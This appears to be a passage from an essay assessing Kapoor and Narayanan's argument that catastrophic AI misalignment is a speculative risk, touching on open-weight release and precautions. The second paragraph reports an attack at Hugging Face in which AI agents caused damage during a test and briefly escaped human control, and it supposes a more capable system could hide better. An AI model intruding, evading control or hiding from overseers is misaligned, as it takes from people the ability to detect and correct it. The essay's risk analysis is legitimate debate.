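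Kapoor and Narayanan mostly answer by doubting that such a system is coming. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misread instructions would fail early. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think better AI can help to detect it.

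The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this reply, because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. It also gives the reply some support, because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the intrusion, and the agents did not escape human control for long. A more capable system might have hidden better, so the attack is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

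A risk that may be zero can still deserve precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled out a collision. Astronomers could settle the question years before the possible impact, but nobody knows whether research on misalignment will produce an answer before a dangerous system exists. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to help build its successors, there may be less time than the 2025 essay assumed.

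They say they are describing the outcome they consider most typical, not a certainty. They also concede that restrictions might help to contain a superintelligence, and advise governments to promote open-weight models cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is easy for most of their programme, since a government that has hired experts and repaired its hospitals' software loses nothing if it later decides to restrict AI. Open-weight models are the exception, because their release is irreversible.
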